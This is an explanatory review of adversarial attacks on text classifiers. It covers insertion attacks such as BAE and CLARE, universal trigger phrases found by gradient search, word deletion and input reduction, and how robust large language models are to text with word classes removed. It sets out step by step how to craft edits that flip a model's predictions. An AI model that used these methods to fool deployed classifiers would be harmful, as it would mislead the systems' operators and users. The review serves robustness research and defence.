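In all three experiments, the reported accuracy is two to four percentage points above the even-spread figure, so the attack changed wrong predictions somewhat more often than correct ones. On IMDB with genre keywords, it corrected about 96% of the wrong predictions. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which probably makes wrong predictions easier to change.

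The published accuracies therefore understate the attack's ability to change labels. They also cannot be compared with accuracies under attack from papers whose attackers skip texts that the classifier had already misclassified.

### The test on author gender

Samanta and Mehta mention only male and female users and don't say what they did with the brand accounts and unknown profiles in CrowdFlower's Twitter data. They probably dropped them, since their 10,020 rows are a plausible number for two classes. *Gender Classification on Twitter Based on Feeds and User Descriptions Using Xlnet-Fasttext* (Alandeta and Suhartono, 2024) counts 11,194 male and female rows in the same data and mentions no confidence threshold. The number of classes matters for the calculation above because, with a third class, an edit could change one wrong label into another.

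The classifier was trained on 8,016 of these texts and tested on the other 2,004. Women and men are almost equally common in the data, so always answering "female" would be right about half the time, and the classifier's accuracy of 63.43% is only modestly better. Others did not get much higher accuracy from the same source. The notebook *NTDS project* reports 60% to 65% for simple text models that also had to recognise brands, and Alandeta and Suhartono reached 71% to 72% with a much larger model.

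Under attack, accuracy fell to 50.10%, about the level of random guessing. By the same calculation, the attack made about 57% of the correct predictions wrong and corrected about 62% of the wrong ones, so the two effects partly cancelled out. For a writer who wants to hide their gender, a corrected prediction is the worst outcome, because the classifier had been wrong about them until the edits. The program can't avoid this unless someone gives it the correct label.

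For this dataset, the row headed "ratio" gives 0.03 for TextFool and 58.53 for the new method. The 58.53 must be a percentage, but the 0.03 can't be, because 0.03% of 2,004 texts is less than one text, and TextFool lowered accuracy by 0.20 points, or about four texts. If 0.03 is a fraction, TextFool changed about 60 predictions, with only slightly more going from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

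### Retraining on the edited texts

Samanta and Mehta then ran the attack on the training texts and retrained each classifier on the edited texts with their correct labels. With genre keywords, accuracy on the edited IMDB reviews rose from 32.55% to 78.46%, and accuracy on the original reviews rose from 74.53% to 78.00%. They take the small gap between the two accuracies after retraining as a sign that the model generalised well. For gender classification, accuracy on the edited texts rose from 50.10% to 60.07%, while accuracy on the original texts fell by almost two percentage points.

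The recovery after retraining is less impressive than it looks, because the edited test texts appear to be the ones made to fool the original classifier. Samanta and Mehta report no new attack on the retrained model, which may only have learned to handle the edits it was retrained on.

The gain on unedited reviews is doubtful too. TextFool changed fewer than 1% of the IMDB predictions, yet retraining on its output lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by more than six points. Its misspellings may have caused the drop. Or accuracy may vary by several points from one training run to the next, in which case a gain of 3.5 points means little. A control run with extra training on unedited reviews would have helped settle this.

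### What the edited reviews look like

Samanta and Mehta used no human judges, so the only evidence on label preservation, apart from the similarity scores, is the handful of examples that they print. One is a positive review of a vampire film. The program made three edits:

- It replaced "winner" with "whiner", so the film is now "a real whiner".
- It deleted "interesting" from "an interesting 2 hours", which leaves "an 2 hours".
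- It replaced "vicious" with "horrible" in a phrase about the blood suckers.

The last edit is good because a vampire may be horrible in an excellent vampire film, and the keywords should exploit this sort of difference between genres. Which source the word came from is not stated. The first edit is bad because it turns the sentence with the clearest praise in the review into a complaint, or into nonsense. A patient reader would guess that the reviewer had meant "winner", and the review still ends with a recommendation to vampire lovers, so it is still positive overall, but the reader has to correct the text to see that.

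The program's rules allow it to delete only adverbs, so it should not have deleted "interesting". Perhaps the software that identifies parts of speech mislabeled it as an adverb, or perhaps the program that produced the examples differed from the published one. The deletion removed an opinion and made the sentence ungrammatical.

The edits to a negative review are clumsy but do less harm to its meaning. The program changed "comedy" to "funny" and "few and far between" to "little and far between", and inserted "greatly" before "meaningful". No reader would think that the reviewer now liked the film. "Greatly" is the only insertion in the printed examples, and it follows the rule for adverbs exactly. In the only tweet shown, "charger broke" became "charger damage", which is bad English but doesn't change the author's gender.

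Five of these seven edits are replacements. That may be typical, since the rules permit deletions and insertions only in special cases, but Samanta and Mehta don't report how often the program used each operation or how much each one lowered accuracy, so their results don't show whether deleting adverbs or inserting them would work alone. In 2018 they published a six-page conference paper on the same topic, *Generating Adversarial Text Samples*.

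Adverbs may not be the best words to delete. In *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, Samadi and Sullivan (2024) made 100 attempts on each of 990 IMDB reviews, removing ten random words each time. This fooled their convolutional network in 12,873 of the 99,000 attempts. Of the successful attempts, 81.7% removed at least one noun and 77.5% removed at least one verb, while adverbs were not among the four most influential parts of speech. This must be partly because nouns are so frequent that almost any ten words from a review will include one. Still, the 2017 rules never allow the program to delete nouns or verbs, and deleting them is more likely than deleting adverbs to leave a sentence that no longer makes sense.

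## How can adding words alone change a prediction?

Samanta and Mehta's program took its new words from fixed lists and inserted only adverbs, always in front of adjectives. Later, more flexible attacks can use a language model to find a word that fits one particular text, or search for a single phrase that changes the predictions for many texts.

### Fitting a word to one text

BAE, the 2020 attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, gets its new words from BERT's masked language model. An attack by insertion alone has five steps:

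1. Rank the words by leave-one-out and start with the most important.
2. Place a mask to the left or right of that word, and take the 50 words that BERT considers most likely to fill it.
3. Discard very common words such as "the", and any word that lowers the semantic similarity score between the edited and original texts below 0.8.
4. Try the remaining words on the victim. If any of them change the label, keep the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop.
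5. Otherwise, keep the word that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go on to the next position.

If BAE inserts a mask between "really" and "moving" in "The film was slow but really moving", the masked language model might suggest "quite" or "fast". Both are grammatical, but with "fast", "moving" no longer refers to emotion. BAE also needs the similarity filter because the model scores how well a word fits its context, and a word that fits can still change the sentence's meaning.

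BAE can replace words, insert words, choose between the two at each position, or replace a word and then insert another beside it. The table shows how each of these four modes affected a BERT classifier's accuracy on two sets of film-review sentences. It also includes TextFooler, which only substitutes synonyms, for comparison. Similarity scores are in brackets.

| Attack | IMDB sentences | MR sentences |
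|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85.28% |
| TextFooler | 32% (0.877) | 30.74% (0.902) |
| BAE, replace | 46% (0.835) | 44.05% (0.871) |
| BAE, insert | 31% (0.929) | 32.05% (0.958) |
| BAE, replace or insert | 22% (0.909) | 20.34% (0.941) |
| BAE, replace and insert | 16% (0.856) | 19.21% (0.917) |

The IMDB column covers 100 test sentences averaging about 18 words, not Stanford's large review dataset, and the classifier had only 900 sentences to learn from. One percentage point is one test sentence. MR has 1,067 test sentences and shows nearly the same pattern, so the advantage of insertion over replacement is probably real for this classifier. It did not hold for every classifier, since an LSTM fell to 22% on the IMDB sentences with replacement and 23% with insertion.

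Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacement was weak against BERT because the classifier and the model proposing the words started from the same parameters. But the inserted words came from the same model, so this can't be the whole explanation. The filters probably matter too. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, while an insertion can be any part of speech and go on either side of an existing word. Insertions also lower the similarity score less, so fewer of them fall below the 0.8 cutoff.

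In a further test on MR, 24.3% of texts needed insertion, meaning that BAE changed BERT's label when it could insert or replace words, but not when it could only replace them. Likewise, 12.9% needed replacement. Both groups include the 5.7% of texts whose label BAE could change only when both edits were available. Excluding these, BAE could change the label of 18.6% of texts by insertion alone but not by replacement alone, and 7.2% by replacement alone but not by insertion alone. More texts needed insertion than replacement in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, though sometimes the difference was only about two percentage points.

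These 2020 results are for small classifiers and don't show how well current models resist insertion. However, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that swaps guided by a masked language model still fool newer systems, including generative language models, and read much better than swaps guided by gradients.

### When praise makes a review negative

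In the best-known BAE example, three insertions turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Any reader would still call the sentence positive, so the classifier is wrong.

The attack inserted "platform" as well as "lovely" and "pleasant", so the two words of praise may not be what made the prediction negative. "Platform" turns the film into something like a streaming service and may account for most of the change, but Garg and Ramakrishnan don't give the probabilities after each step. The replace-and-insert mode produced better evidence that words of praise can make a prediction negative: "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises." This sentence is fluent and contains more praise than the original, yet BERT labelled it negative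 too. Evidently the classifier was not simply adding up good and bad words. "Pleasant" may have appeared too rarely in the 900 training sentences for BERT to learn that it is positive.

Most of BAE's edits made the sentiment harder for people to identify than these did. Garg and Ramakrishnan took 100 sentences from each of three datasets, mixed them with successful attacks on BERT, and asked three annotators for the sentiment of each. Depending on the dataset, the annotators were right about 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of the texts with replacements, and 79% to 84% of those with both replacements and insertions. They were right about 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts.

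The annotators also rated how natural each sentence looked, from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly original). On two of the datasets, original texts averaged about 4.3, texts with replacements 3.9, texts with both replacements and insertions 3.7 to 3.8, and TextFooler's texts 3.2 to 3.4. Adding insertions made the attack stronger but worsened the results of both human evaluations. Nobody rated texts with insertions alone, so the effect of BAE's insertion-only attack on human judgments is unknown.

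Three annotators is a small sample, and a much larger survey was less favourable to BAE. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), readers gave 55.4% of BAE's texts the original sentiment label, compared with 88.8% of unedited texts.

### CLARE: inserting anywhere, and merging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, presented a similar attack called CLARE. It uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill the masks and has three actions:

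- Replace puts a mask in place of one word.
- Insert puts a mask between two words.
- Merge puts a single mask in place of two neighbouring words.

If a merge masks "New York" and RoBERTa fills the mask with "York", the merge has deleted a word. Li and colleagues allowed merging only within noun phrases, to keep the text grammatical.

For each action, a candidate word z must pass two thresholds, k for fluency and ℓ for similarity:

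p(z | masked text) > k and sim(x, x with z) > ℓ

The first probability comes from RoBERTa. From the words that pass, CLARE picks the one that makes the victim model give the correct label the lowest probability. It does this for all three actions at every position, keeps the best action for each position, and applies them from strongest to weakest until the predicted label changes.

BAE chooses where to insert a word by deleting existing words and checking how the prediction changes. CLARE tests the insertions themselves, which is more direct but takes many more queries. An attack took about seven seconds per text on a single graphics card. Only one of BAE's four modes limits insertions to positions beside replaced words, though Li and colleagues claim that BAE always does this.

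Against BERT classifiers, CLARE succeeded on 79.7% of Yelp reviews and 97.8% of SST-2 sentences, changing 10.3% and 7.5% of the words. TextFooler succeeded on 77.0% and 89.8%, but changed 16.6% and 14.9% of the words. Li and colleagues tested insertion, replacement and merging separately only on news articles, which the classifier sorted by topic. Insertion alone succeeded on 68.1%, replacement on 66.7%, merging on 47.2%, and all three together on 79.1%. Without the fluency threshold, the full attack succeeded on 95.7%, but its texts were much less fluent. Without the similarity threshold, it succeeded on 82.4%, only about three percentage points more than with it, so that threshold blocked few of the edits the attack needed.

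One Yelp review shows why insertion can work so well. The reviewer praised a noodle soup whose broth "doesn't just taste like hot water" and said orders come out fast. CLARE inserted "bland" after "taste" and "awfully" before "fast", and BERT's label changed to negative. Both words often appear in complaints, but the review is still positive because "doesn't" negates "bland" and "awfully" only means "very".

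Human judgements of CLARE vary with the task. On news articles, crowd workers chose the correct topic for 68% of the edited texts and 71% of the originals, so the edits made the topic only slightly harder to identify. On sentiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 55.4% of CLARE's texts kept their original label, the same figure as for BAE. The difference between tasks makes sense because one extra adjective can easily reverse an opinion but rarely changes an article's topic from sport to business.

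Li and colleagues also retrained the news classifier with the texts CLARE had generated added to the training data. Unlike Samanta and Mehta, they then ran a new attack on the retrained model. The attack's success rate fell from 79.1% to 61.1%, and accuracy on unedited articles fell by only 0.2 points.

### Why insertion scores well on similarity

Insertion had the highest similarity score of BAE's four modes for every classifier and dataset. Garg and Ramakrishnan explain that all the original words are still there, in their original order. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that software represents a text of n different words by its word counts, so that each word adds a 1 to the vector. Inserting one new word, or replacing one word with a new one, then gives these cosines:

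- insertion: √(n / (n + 1))
- replacement: (n − 1) / n

Inserting one word into the seven-word sentence "The film was slow but really moving" gives a score of 0.94, while replacing one gives 0.86. For a 20-word text, the scores are 0.98 and 0.95. Replacement lowers the score about twice as much because it removes a shared word as well as adding a new one. The formula also doesn't measure the new word's meaning, so adding "rather" or "never" to the seven-word sentence gives the same score of 0.94.

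Sentence encoders have a similar weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored both at 0.95. This was a hard case, and over a whole dataset the closest paraphrases scored higher than the negated sentences 77% of the time, although looser paraphrases did so only about half the time.

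Length makes the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of a longer text. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in sentences. They measured how much the similarity scores for "not" overlapped with those for articles, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). For LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, the overlap was 0.36 on short English sentences and 0.56 when the sample included long ones. These figures are rough, because random placement often produces nonsense rather than a true negation. But a grammatical example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two long, nearly identical sentences had a similarity score of 0.96, and negating one raised the score to 0.98.

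None of these tests used the Universal Sentence Encoder, on which BAE and CLARE rely. BAE's results are more direct evidence. Its replace-and-insert mode had higher similarity scores than its replace mode, but annotators recovered the correct sentiment from its output less often. Garg and Ramakrishnan themselves conclude that the encoder is a poor substitute for human readers.

BAE's other filters only partly prevent insertions that reverse a sentence's meaning. The filter for common words blocks "not" but probably lets "never" and "hardly" through. In sentiment tasks, BAE also filters out antonyms, which helps when "bad" might replace "good" but not when a word is inserted, because there is no original word to compare it with.

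### One phrase for many texts

BAE and CLARE have to query the victim for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a short phrase, called a universal trigger, that pushes the victim towards a chosen label whatever text follows it. Finding a trigger requires white-box access to a model, but anyone can then add it to the start of a text without querying the victim.

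The search minimises the average loss for the wrong label ỹ over a set of texts:

average over texts x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here t is the trigger and f(t; x) is the classifier's output when t stands in front of x. A low loss means that the classifier gives ỹ a high probability. To turn positive reviews negative, the search starts with "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews and calculates the gradient of the loss for each trigger word's embedding e. It then estimates how the loss would change if a different word, with embedding e′, took that place:

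estimated change = (e′ − e) · gradient

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, that "the" is (0.2, 0.1) and that the gradient is (−1.0, 0.5). Replacing "the" with a word at (1.2, −0.3) would change the loss by an estimated −1.2, so that word looks promising, while a word at (0.1, 0.5) would raise the loss by an estimated 0.3. This calculation takes little enough compute to run for the whole vocabulary. Because it assumes that the loss changes linearly, the search tests the 20 best words on real texts before choosing one. It repeats this for each position and each new batch until the trigger stops improving.

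Wallace and colleagues excluded words on a list of sentiment terms, since changing a prediction by putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would show little. Against an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, their search for trigger phrases found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", lowered accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. One word reduced accuracy on positive sentences to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

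The triggers probably work because some words happen to occur more often with one label in the training data. Wallace and colleagues tested this on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made a classifier predict "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which that sentence did follow from the first. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with that label. They didn't repeat the analysis for sentiment, but "comedy" may well be more common in positive reviews than in negative ones.

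### Triggers that sound natural

"Zoning tapping fiennes" looks like a mistake to a reader, though it doesn't change their opinion of the review. It is also easy to filter because its words are rare. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found that they occurred 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary sentences.

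They therefore used a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search changes the numbers instead of the words, keeps them close to their starting values so that the phrase stays fluent, and still excludes sentiment words. Putting "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" in front of positive sentences lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 89.00% to 26.95%. A trigger of the same length from the earlier method lowered it to 15.51%, so fluency made the attack weaker. People judged 44% of the natural-sounding attack texts to be natural, compared with 23% for the earlier triggers and 83% for real text. The triggers also lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier that the search had never used, by 14 percentage points on positive sentences and 51 on negative ones.

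Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, posted in May 2026, tried a simpler route to natural triggers. They keep the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues but accept only three-word patterns that are common in English, such as adverb, adjective, noun. A beam search keeps the five best partial triggers at each step, and each trigger gets this score:

score = classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

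The loss here is for the correct label, so a high score is good for the attacker. Perplexity measures how unlikely the phrase is according to GPT-2, an early language model, and is lower for fluent phrases. (The 5 is the same for every trigger and makes no difference to the ranking.)

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" reduced accuracy on positive sentences from 91% to 4%, and triggers such as "wondrously radiant vitality" reduced accuracy on negative sentences from 89% to 12%. The gradients helped, because randomly chosen candidates that went through the same filters reduced accuracy only to 9% on positive sentences and 27% on negative ones.

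These numbers can't be fairly compared with the weaker 2019 results because the new triggers are openly positive or negative. A review that begins with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and goes on to praise the film contradicts itself, so "negative" is a reasonable answer. Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried "bad bad bad", without searching for a trigger, and accuracy on positive sentences fell to 38%. Much of the effect therefore comes from adding strong opinions, not from a hidden weakness in the classifier. The 2019 trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is less readable, but it is better evidence of a real mistake because it expresses no opinion.

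Adding the trigger did not change the prediction for some reviews. One calls its film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but "kind of heartwarming", and the classifier still labelled the review positive. Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to what comes after "but".

They also tried to make the classifier more robust. In each of 100 rounds, they generated new triggers, added them to the start of training texts, and trained the model further with the correct labels. Accuracy on negative sentences with a trigger rose from 3% (12% in their abstract) to 49% when every training text had a trigger, and to 33% when they also included the original texts. Accuracy without a trigger rose slightly in the better run, from 82.5% to 83.9%.

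Both accuracies seem to cover only negative sentences, since the published figures match whole numbers of sentences out of 428, the number of negative sentences in the validation set. They therefore may not show that retraining made the classifier more robust without reducing its overall accuracy, because a classifier that had just become more likely to label sentences negative would also improve on both measures. Only accuracy on positive sentences would distinguish these two explanations, and Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report it for the retrained model.

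## What happens when words are only taken away?

Deletion removes some of the evidence for a text's label, while insertion keeps all the original words. Deleting "slow" from "The film was slow but really moving" leaves a positive review, but deleting "moving" leaves "The film was slow but really", which is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Evaluators therefore have to decide the correct label for a shortened text before they can call a classifier's answer wrong.

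### Two opposite failures

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) distinguish over-sensitivity from under-sensitivity in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*. A classifier is over-sensitive if it changes its prediction when an unimportant word is deleted, and under-sensitive if it keeps its prediction when the words that justified it are deleted.

Attacks test for over-sensitivity. Their success rates can't reveal under-sensitivity and can even make it look like robustness, because every attack on a positive review would fail against a classifier that labelled every text positive. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it either, since the test sentences are complete.

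It is hard to say how much a classifier's confidence should fall when it loses a word. Deleting "the" should change little, while deleting "not" can reverse the meaning. Welbl and colleagues therefore chose a weak requirement, that deleting words should never make the predicted label y more probable:

p(y | x with any words missing) ≤ p(y | x)

They admit that words such as "somewhat" can be exceptions, but these were rare in their data. The data came from inference tasks, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The requirement suits sentiment less well because many reviews mix praise with criticism. Deleting "slow" from the example ought to make "positive" more probable.

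On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, their model often broke even this weak rule. For 20% of the test examples, they could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence.

### Reducing a text to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a procedure that looks for under-sensitivity directly. They call it input reduction:

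1. Record the model's prediction for the full text.
2. Score every word by leave-one-out, or by a gradient that approximates it.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. If the prediction is still the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

This is a deletion attack in reverse, since it removes the least important words and keeps the label. One would expect the remaining words to be the ones that justify the prediction. To make the remaining text as short as they could, Feng and colleagues added a beam search that considers up to five of the lowest-scoring words at each step.

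The researchers' main experiments used SNLI, SQuAD and VQA rather than sentiment data. SQuAD is a reading test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and VQA asks questions about images. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, image or premise complete. For each task, they also gave crowd workers 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the full text and another saw the shortened version.

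| Task | Text to shorten | Average words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, remnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Question | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | Hypothesis | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | Hypothesis | | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | Hypothesis | | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | Question | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD percentages are F1 scores, which count partly correct answers. The models still got all of these examples right, because input reduction keeps the prediction unchanged. Their confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

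Another example shows how such a reduction goes wrong. A paragraph reported that the Panthers had practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and the model gave "Broncos" the lowest score of any word in it. Without that word, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence.

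Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to the right answers on complete texts but doesn't teach it to be unsure about fragments. The researchers also gave 150 SNLI remnants to a second model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, so both models had probably learned some of the same cues from the data.

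They then trained the models further to be unsure about the remnants, by maximising

Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x̃))

Here x is a complete text, x̃ is a remnant, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. H is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. The average remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI. Human accuracy on the new SQuAD remnants was 51.6%, up from 31.7%. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length didn't help.

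Feng and colleagues also tried input reduction on IMDB reviews and mention similar results, without giving figures. A short remnant is weaker evidence of a flaw in a sentiment classifier than in a question-answering model, because "superb" alone is good evidence that a review is positive, while "did" is no evidence about Tesla's spending. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of Order* that the sentiment of a single salient word predicts the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. A two-class classifier must also give some label to an empty text. If that label is "positive", input reduction may shorten many positive reviews to almost nothing without exposing a mistake. High confidence in a meaningless remnant is therefore better evidence of a flaw than the remnant's length.

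*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a BERT classifier that predicts sentiment towards one aspect of what a review describes. Most of the remnants it discusses could be interpreted sensibly. These are a few selected examples, but they support the view that input reduction produces less nonsense on sentiment.

### Half a sentence

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) deleted the least important half of each SST-2 sentence, as measured by gradients. RoBERTa's sentiment prediction stayed the same for 82.5% of the sentences. Its confidence averaged about 99% across all the ways they damaged the sentences, including shuffling the words. "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" became "a–n won do to franchise", and the classifier called both versions negative with 99.96% confidence. Crowd workers judged 86%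 of a sample of such half-deleted texts incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals.

That result may include both failures. The prediction changed for 17.5% of the sentences, although the deleted words were supposed to matter least. It stayed the same for the other 82.5%, which is less clearly a mistake. Gupta and colleagues argue that a meaningless text has no correct label, so a reliable classifier should agree with its earlier prediction only about half the time. That is too strict for sentiment, because "awful" still suggests a negative review when the words around it make no sense. When they asked people to label damaged texts, accuracy fell from 77% to 35%, but this was only on an inference task.

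There is also some doubt about which half they deleted. Their formula multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient of the loss. Words that support the label make the loss smaller, so they should get low scores, yet Gupta and colleagues treat low-scoring words as unimportant. If their program followed the printed formula, it deleted the supporting words, and the 82.5% is more worrying than it looks. In the franchise example, the deleted words did include "by-the-numbers" and the "n't" of "won't", which made the sentence critical.

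### Sentences without nouns, verbs or adjectives

Deleting a whole word class avoids this problem because it requires no importance score. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) used software to tag each word's part of speech, then deleted every word in one class, such as nouns. They did this for eight word classes on eight language tasks and fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model for each set-up.

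On the 872 development sentences of SST-2, a RoBERTa model that had learned from complete sentences got these results:

| Test sentences | Accuracy | Correct sentences | Of these, lexicon finds the right polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.61% | 825 | not given |
| No nouns | 87.27% | 761 | 383 |
| No verbs | 89.33% | 779 | not given |
| No nouns or adjectives | 77% | 672 | 125 |

Without nouns, "It proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study" becomes "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding". The opinion is still easy to recognise, although the statement is incomplete. Talman and colleagues say that such fragments are not necessarily a problem for sentiment analysis.

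It is harder to explain how the classifier got 77% of the sentences right with both nouns and adjectives removed. A sentiment lexicon, which lists words with their usual polarity, found the right sentiment in only 125 of the 672 sentences. Verbs such as "fails" and adverbs such as "unfortunately" can still reveal an opinion, but a good lexicon should include many of those. The classifier may also have used words that express no opinion but are more common in one kind of review.

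The lexicon's mistakes probably account for part of the gap. For example, it labelled one sentence positive, although the version without nouns still reads "an unclassifiably awful in - and". Talman and colleagues don't report how often the lexicon was right about complete sentences, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 547 sentences lacked an obvious sentiment word.

RoBERTa may also be reconstructing some of what is missing, since it was originally trained to fill in hidden words. On a paraphrase dataset, it guessed a hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. Sentiment classification may not require the exact word, only one of roughly the right kind.

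### Deleting selected words as an attack

Removing every noun is a crude edit that nobody would make to an actual review. Samadi and Sullivan's random deletions fooled a convolutional network in 13% of attempts, and they then built an attack that chooses which words to delete. It first makes many copies of each review, removes different nouns, verbs and adjectives from each copy, and records which copies fool the classifier. A second neural network learns from these examples to predict whether a set of deletions will work. The attack then makes 100 altered copies of each of 100 new reviews and keeps the 100 copies with the highest predicted chance of success.

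The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attack could remove all three parts of speech.

| Words removed | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

These figures overstate how vulnerable an average review is. The program chose 100 texts out of 10,000, and the published procedure doesn't stop it from choosing many versions of the same easy review. Each of the 100 texts accounts for one percentage point, which may help explain why removing 1% of the words from IMDB reviews appeared to do more damage than removing 15%. The program also replaced each removed word with a placeholder, so the network was responding to masked words rather than true deletions.

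In one example, removing a single adjective or verb changed the label of an IMDB review from negative to positive. The reviewer begins with "my complaints", says the film "crawls along", and concludes that it falls short. A reader would almost certainly still call the review negative, so this is a clear case of over-sensitivity.

The 15% accuracy on Yelp is harder to interpret. Removing 15% of the words from a short review, all of them nouns, verbs and adjectives, may remove every opinion in it. If "rude" and "terrible" are deleted from a restaurant complaint, the classifier has not made an obvious mistake by changing its label. Samadi and Sullivan report no check by human readers, so nobody knows how many of the changed labels were mistakes and how many were reasonable for the altered text.

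### Large language models

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the word-class experiments with eight large language models and several fine-tuned BERT-type encoders. The language models included Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.7 and the older GPT-4o.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that damaged input pushes language models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of the items in MNLI, an inference dataset, when the items were complete, and to 87% when their nouns were removed. Raw accuracy then overstates how much information the model has lost. To correct for this, they calculate a centred accuracy. They subtract each answer's average score over the whole test set from its score on each item, then pick the answer with the highest result.

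Suppose a model gives three reviews without nouns the following invented scores, and that only the third is really negative:

| Review | Positive | Negative | Raw answer | Centred scores | Centred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Positive | 0.15, −0.15 | Positive |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Positive | 0.05, −0.05 | Positive |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Positive | −0.20, 0.20 | Negative |

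The averages are 0.75 and 0.25. Raw accuracy is two out of three, but centring shows that the model could still tell the third review from the others. Centring is the right way to measure how much information survives a deletion, but not to predict whether an attack will work, because users see the model's raw answer.

To compare models that start from different accuracies, they calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

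R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − c) / (accuracy on complete text − c)

where c is the accuracy of guessing. Apart from Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, every system retained between 36% and 72% on MNLI without nouns, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a harder inference dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 retained 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

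One explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. Another is that MNLI contains shortcuts, such as "not" and "never" in hypotheses that contradict the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested both explanations with 368 new items, based on Wikipedia text too recent for any of the models to have seen. They had some items written in the style of MNLI and others written without its best-known cues. Without nouns, the models retained 50% to 75% on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed "not" and "never", the models retained less on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free ones (62% to 74%). Shortcuts can explain this pattern, but memorisation can't, because the items were new. Most of the items had only one human annotator, but the difference was in the same direction for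 every model tested.

There is much less evidence for sentiment. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say only that models keep most of their performance on SST-2, as in 2022. Applying their formula to the 2022 results for RoBERTa, with c = 50%, gives 84% without nouns, 88% without verbs and 61% without nouns and adjectives. There is little sign that memorisation is responsible. When they hid a word in each SST-2 sentence, Qwen3.8-27B restored it only 13.6% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight datasets they list.

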